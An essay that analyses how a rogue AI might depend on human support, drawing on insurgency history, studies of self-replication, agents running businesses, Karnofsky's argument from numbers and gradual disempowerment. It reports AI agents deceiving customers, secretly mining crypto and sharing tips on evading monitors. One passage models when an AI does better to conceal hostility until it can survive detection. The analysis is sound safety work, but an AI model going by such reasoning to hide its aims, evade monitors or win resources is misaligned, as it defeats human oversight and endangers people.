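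The offer may cost nothing. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled a ruler who robs two groups that could remove him only by acting together. If one group proposed a revolt, the ruler would offer the other a share of the first group's wealth to stay loyal. The first group foresees this and never proposes a revolt, so the ruler keeps power without paying the bribe.

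Militant groups have used force to similar effect. The Shining Path attacked rebellious villages one at a time, and AQI killed the founders of the Anbar People's Council before other tribes or the Americans could protect them. A capable AI might have more to offer than these groups did, such as a military advantage for one country or a profitable discovery for one company. The agents did nothing like this in July, when they were only trying to get the answers to a test.

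Competition can divide people without any scheming by an AI. "Pacing the Frontier" says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and American labs fear that China would overtake them if they did. This is harder to solve than the stag hunt, where a hunter who is sure of the others will join them. A company that is sure its rivals will slow down may instead see a chance to get ahead. Public promises would help in a stag hunt because they make each side more confident of the others, but in a race the companies would also need a way to check that the promises were kept and punish anyone who broke them.

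The September calls therefore achieved less than their speed suggests. Within nine hours, four labs endorsed a slower pace, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted a few days later that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

A common enemy can still unite rivals. Around eighty members with conflicting interests joined the coalition against Islamic State, which threatened many of them and had little to offer any of them in return for staying out. A rogue AI that attacked everyone at once might provoke a similar alliance, but governments would find it harder to unite against one that remained useful to some of them while it harmed others.

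## Would a rogue AI need human support?

Losing human support could hurt a rogue AI only if it depended on people, as the GIA depended on villagers. Today's AI systems need many people to make their chips, supply their electricity and pay their bills. But hardly any of these people have to approve of a particular AI, or even know that it exists, for it to keep running. The effect of backlash would therefore depend on which people a rogue AI needed, and whether they could find out what they were supporting and stop.

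### Shelter, silence and money

No study seems to have compared the needs of militants and AI systems item by item, so the table is an inference from cases of armed groups and from how AI systems run today.

| What militants draw from civilians | Nearest equivalent for an AI | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Computers, electricity, cooling and repairs | Data-centre owners, power companies, technicians, chip makers |
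| Silence | People who do not notice it or do not report it | The developer's staff, security teams, other AI systems |
| Food and money | A budget, earnings or stolen funds | Owners, customers, banks |
| Recruits | More copies, other AI systems, human helpers | Owners of computers, developers, the helpers themselves |
| Legitimacy | Permission to keep running | Owners, regulators, voters |

In some ways an AI is easier to cut off from what it needs than a guerrilla band. Guerrillas can live for weeks on stolen crops, but an AI stops as soon as its computers lose power, and the largest models need specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres at known locations. However, an armed group breaks up when it loses its food and shelter, while a model stored on a forgotten disk needs no electricity, and someone could run it again years later.

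An AI could also gain recruits much faster. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat a group of AI agents as a biologist would treat an animal population. The group gains members by starting new agents or by winning over AI systems that are already running. It loses them when they run out of money for computing or when someone shuts them down. In each round, the group grows if

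chance that an attempt to add members succeeds × proportional gain from a success > share of members lost.

Suppose defenders shut down 20% of the agents in each round, and a successful attempt makes the group 50% larger. The group then grows only if more than 40% of attempts succeed (0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4). If agents succeed more often in larger groups, a small group may die out while a larger group of identical agents keeps growing. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. If it is roughly right, people who report rogue agents help most while the group is still small.

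### An AI on other people's machines

The most capable AI systems run on computers owned by a few companies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists seven large American companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a handful of others as controlling leading AI research, with a parallel effort in China. A rogue AI that stayed on such computers would be much like a rebel group with a single foreign sponsor. It could ignore the public, but only as long as the owner kept it running.

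In this situation backlash would work through the owner, or through a government with power over the owner. Nobody would have to take the risks that informers took in Iraq, but ordinary people could do little directly. The owner would have to know that something was wrong and want to stop it, and in July OpenAI at first did not know. A company might hesitate to switch off a profitable system whose victims were somewhere else.

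An AI could escape this dependence by copying itself to computers without their owners' knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for this ability "speculative" because the two studies that tested it had conflicting results. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that newer models have copied themselves to other machines in tests. Outside a test, the copies would also have to avoid detection and keep finding computers to run on.

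### An AI that pays or deceives people

Rebels who sell diamonds still need traders and arms dealers, but they do not need to be liked. An AI with money could be in the same position. Cloud companies rent computers to customers they never meet, and technicians replace faulty parts without asking what the machine is doing. Some people already work for an AI knowingly. *World's first AI store manager*, an episode page from an American technology broadcaster, describes an agent called Luna that had a $100,000 budget, leased a shop in San Francisco, bargained with suppliers and hired staff.

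A rogue AI would have to cover its costs. *On Economics of ASI Agents* argues that a dangerous agent needs computing power, which someone has to pay for, and that writers on AI safety underrate this constraint. AI systems can already make money in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending-machine business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500.

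They have done much worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
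| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that lost the least made no sales. But 77 hours is a short time for any new business, and the rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages, which a rogue AI would be free to send.

Breaking such rules did not help the models in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each of the seven had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing, or roughly $133 per model per day. One model collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them, which drew a public complaint. Another sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The providers were able to stop the model's emails, which an angry recipient could not do, because the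 model depended on them to send any.

In *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a developer describes a longer trial that also failed. The agent had a small sum in cryptocurrency and orders to cover its own costs. It made about $1.11 in a month, while its server cost about $10 a day.

AI agents have had their best results running businesses that already had customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a network of agents more than doubled one company's monthly revenue. A second company's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third company was too new to judge. Higher revenue does not necessarily mean a profit. A human owner approves the most important decisions.

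An AI could also try to support itself with stolen resources. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent tried to turn computing power into money by mining cryptocurrency while researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it.

These trials suggest that AI systems cannot yet reliably support themselves by honest trade. The trials are weak evidence about the next few years, because the models are improving quickly and a single profitable agent could pay for others.

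If an AI did become profitable, public disapproval alone would not hurt it. The RUF's experience suggests that the AI's opponents would do better to target its income, as the UN targeted the RUF's by banning Liberian diamonds. They would have to get banks, cloud companies and customers to stop dealing with the AI. Those companies and customers could stop only if they knew who they were dealing with, so the AI would depend heavily on hiding its identity.

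### An AI with its own industry

An AI would not need human approval or services if it could run the mines, factories and power stations that keep it going. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. If every human died, such an AI could still repair its equipment and keep growing in number. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how far off it is. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, a less than 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

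Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee points out that robots have nothing as good as the human hand, break down often and are expensive to repair. In about 2020 he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they are not. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving fast. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that build copies of themselves, a possibility Lee considers more remote.

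Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do these jobs, since automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

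An AI should come to need fewer people long before it can do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people. She expects machines to take over most of this work and wonders whether a few thousand people could eventually do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher, because so many small jobs have to be done in particular places, such as at a mine in Chile.

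Cotra tracks this number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The history of armed groups also suggests that coerced support can be enough. Villagers in Mozambique fed Renamo every week and hated doing it. Tens of millions of workers around the world could stop an AI's supply chain by refusing to work, though they would find it hard to organise. A few thousand could organise more easily, but an AI could also watch, pay or threaten every one of them.

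An AI that still depended on people would destroy itself by killing everyone. This gives people some protection against extinction but little against coercion, and only if the AI is trying to survive. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio warns that one or a few people who want to kill on a huge scale could deliberately build a rogue AI once the method is widely available. Aum Shinrikyo shows that apocalyptic groups can attract scientists and money. An AI that carried out such a group's wishes might not try to survive.

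### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagined an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Drawing on a forecasting report by Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for

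10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, so their numbers might reach billions.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computers could support about 6.8 million AI workers on a 40-hour week in early 2026, equivalent to about 1.5 million working around the clock. Karnofsky's 300 million would need roughly 200 times as much computing if each copy used as much as a current agent. But his example was set in about 2036, and both figures depend heavily on guesses about how much computing a worker needs.

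Karnofsky expected switching off a rogue AI's computers to be harder than it sounds. People would build AI systems and spread them through the economy because it was profitable. The systems would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid hopeless uprisings. Meanwhile, some could use human allies to obtain property where they could run safely. Keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could make money and rent computers to run more copies of itself.

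Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the AI systems would work together against people, and left the question of whether they would for later. Systems from rival developers might have conflicting aims, and a plot with millions of members would be hard to keep secret. He thought similar training might give them similar aims, which is possible but unproven.

Lee's doubts about robots also apply here. Three hundred million AI remote workers could not repair a power line without people or machines to do it for them. On Karnofsky's account, however, they would need people most while they were still few and well behaved, and that need would be at its lowest by the time they attacked. If so, a backlash that began only after an attack would come when people had the least support left to withdraw.

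### Institutions that stop needing people

People might lose their power to withhold support even if no AI ever rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even dictators need obedient police and have to worry about revolt.

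AI could weaken the checks that citizens have on their government. If AI did most of the work, strikes would cause less disruption, and people without wages would have too little to spend for a boycott to matter much. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might help a government stop a protest before it grew.

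The obvious remedies could create new problems. If the state taxed AI companies and gave the money to everyone, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to obtain even basic necessities. They also think nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

Jedlička objects that this account treats people as onlookers. Workers have often fought technologies that threatened them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better, as American screenwriters did in their 2023 strike, which was partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so people would not lose their influence everywhere at once.

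This is a good reason to expect conflict, but it does not show that people would win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Opponents of gradual change might also lack a single attack or an obvious culprit to blame, both of which helped the opponents of AQI and ETA. People who lose their jobs one company at a time may blame their employers, foreigners or the government. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance would also have to come early, because strikes and boycotts work only while somebody still needs the people taking part.

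Such changes would also help a rogue AI that appeared later. The public would already have lost much of its bargaining power, and the AI could take over automated factories and armies instead of building them.

### Hiding until it is safe

Atiyah wanted Zarqawi to hide his hostility until he held power. Zarqawi ignored him, but a more patient AI might hide its hostility without being told to. If it expected visible harm to provoke a response that could destroy it, it would have a reason to avoid causing such harm until it could survive the response.

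A simple calculation, which is an inference rather than a published model, shows what its choice might depend on. Suppose an AI that acts now succeeds with probability *a*, and one that waits succeeds with probability *b*. While it waits, its developer may discover or replace it, with probability *d*. Waiting is better if

(1 − d) × b > a.

With invented values of 10% for *a* and 80% for *b*, an AI that has a 50% chance of being caught or replaced does better to wait, because waiting gives it a 40% chance of success. If the chance of being caught or replaced is 90%, waiting gives it only an 8% chance of success, so it does better to act at once, even though it will probably fail. Close monitoring and frequent replacement could therefore bring on some early attacks, while the AI was still weak enough to defeat. Those attacks could still do serious harm, but they would also warn people of the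 danger, which an AI that waited would not do.

Concealment of this kind requires an AI to understand its own position and deceive people consistently. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible" and the evidence for situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, "weakly implausible". These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely these abilities are, and they too cover evidence only up to mid-2025. OpenAI's agents have since shared tips on avoiding human monitors, but they did so carelessly, on a public website.

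Clumsy AI systems will probably keep causing visible incidents, and people will probably keep reacting to them. If incidents then become less frequent, people might mistakenly take this as proof of safety, when the remaining rogue systems may be better at hiding. The quiet in Anbar in early 2006 was similarly misleading.

### People who take its side

Some people may not want to see an AI punished. Kulveit and colleagues note the rise of AI romantic partners and the growing number of people who describe leading models as close friends. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Asking a company to keep a product is legal and far from helping a rogue AI, but the protests showed that attachment to a particular model can lead people to organise on its behalf.

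Money could bring a rogue AI a larger group of helpers. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of investors, employees and others who live off the AI industry, opposed by a resistance movement of people whom AI has harmed. The loyalists could help a rogue AI without supporting it, by resisting a shutdown that would ruin them or insisting that reports of the danger were exaggerated. Bengio adds that an AI skilled with language could learn to influence people's emotions and beliefs, so some of its helpers might not realise what they were helping.

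A rogue AI might need very few committed helpers. For example, if 100 million people used a model and one in 100,000 would break the law for it (both numbers are invented), it would have 1,000 helpers, as many as some armed groups have fighters, even if almost everyone else was hostile. The helpers could rent computers, open bank accounts or repair machines.

Human helpers would also be a weakness. They could reveal what they knew, quarrel, or change their minds, as Abu Hamza did when he read the GIA's defence of its massacres. People who cared about an AI because it had been kind to them might turn on it if it killed someone, or they might excuse it, as some Afghan villagers seem to have excused the Taliban. There seems to be no comparable research on how users who are attached to an AI would react if it caused serious harm.

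### AI systems as informers

A rogue AI may depend less on people than on other AI systems, which increasingly do the work around it and some of which watch for intruders. Crawley and Tanaka count running AI systems as possible recruits, and cite the Hugging Face incident as a case of agents recruiting others. Yet some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack, much like people who stay neutral in an insurgency. A system that alerted a human would be acting as an informer, and could do far more damage to the rogue AI.

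Other AI systems have no relatives to avenge, so whether harm to people would turn them against a rogue system depends on how developers have trained them. Copies of the same model may share the flaw that made one go wrong. Systems from different developers are less likely to share it, so they may make better informers, as residents of Iraq's mixed districts may have done. This is only an analogy, and it would fail if the systems found it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

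An AI informer would also need someone to tell. If it reports a problem to a log that nobody reads, it is little more able to help than a villager who lives a day's walk from the nearest garrison.

Kalyvas's argument about collective punishment may also apply to AI. After a serious attack, governments might be tempted to shut down every AI system they could reach, and that might be the only safe course if they could not tell which systems were dangerous. But it would also remove the systems that were helping to find the culprit, as Hugging Face's did in July. And if some AI systems do act to keep themselves running, a policy of shutting them all down would give those systems no reason to report a rogue one.
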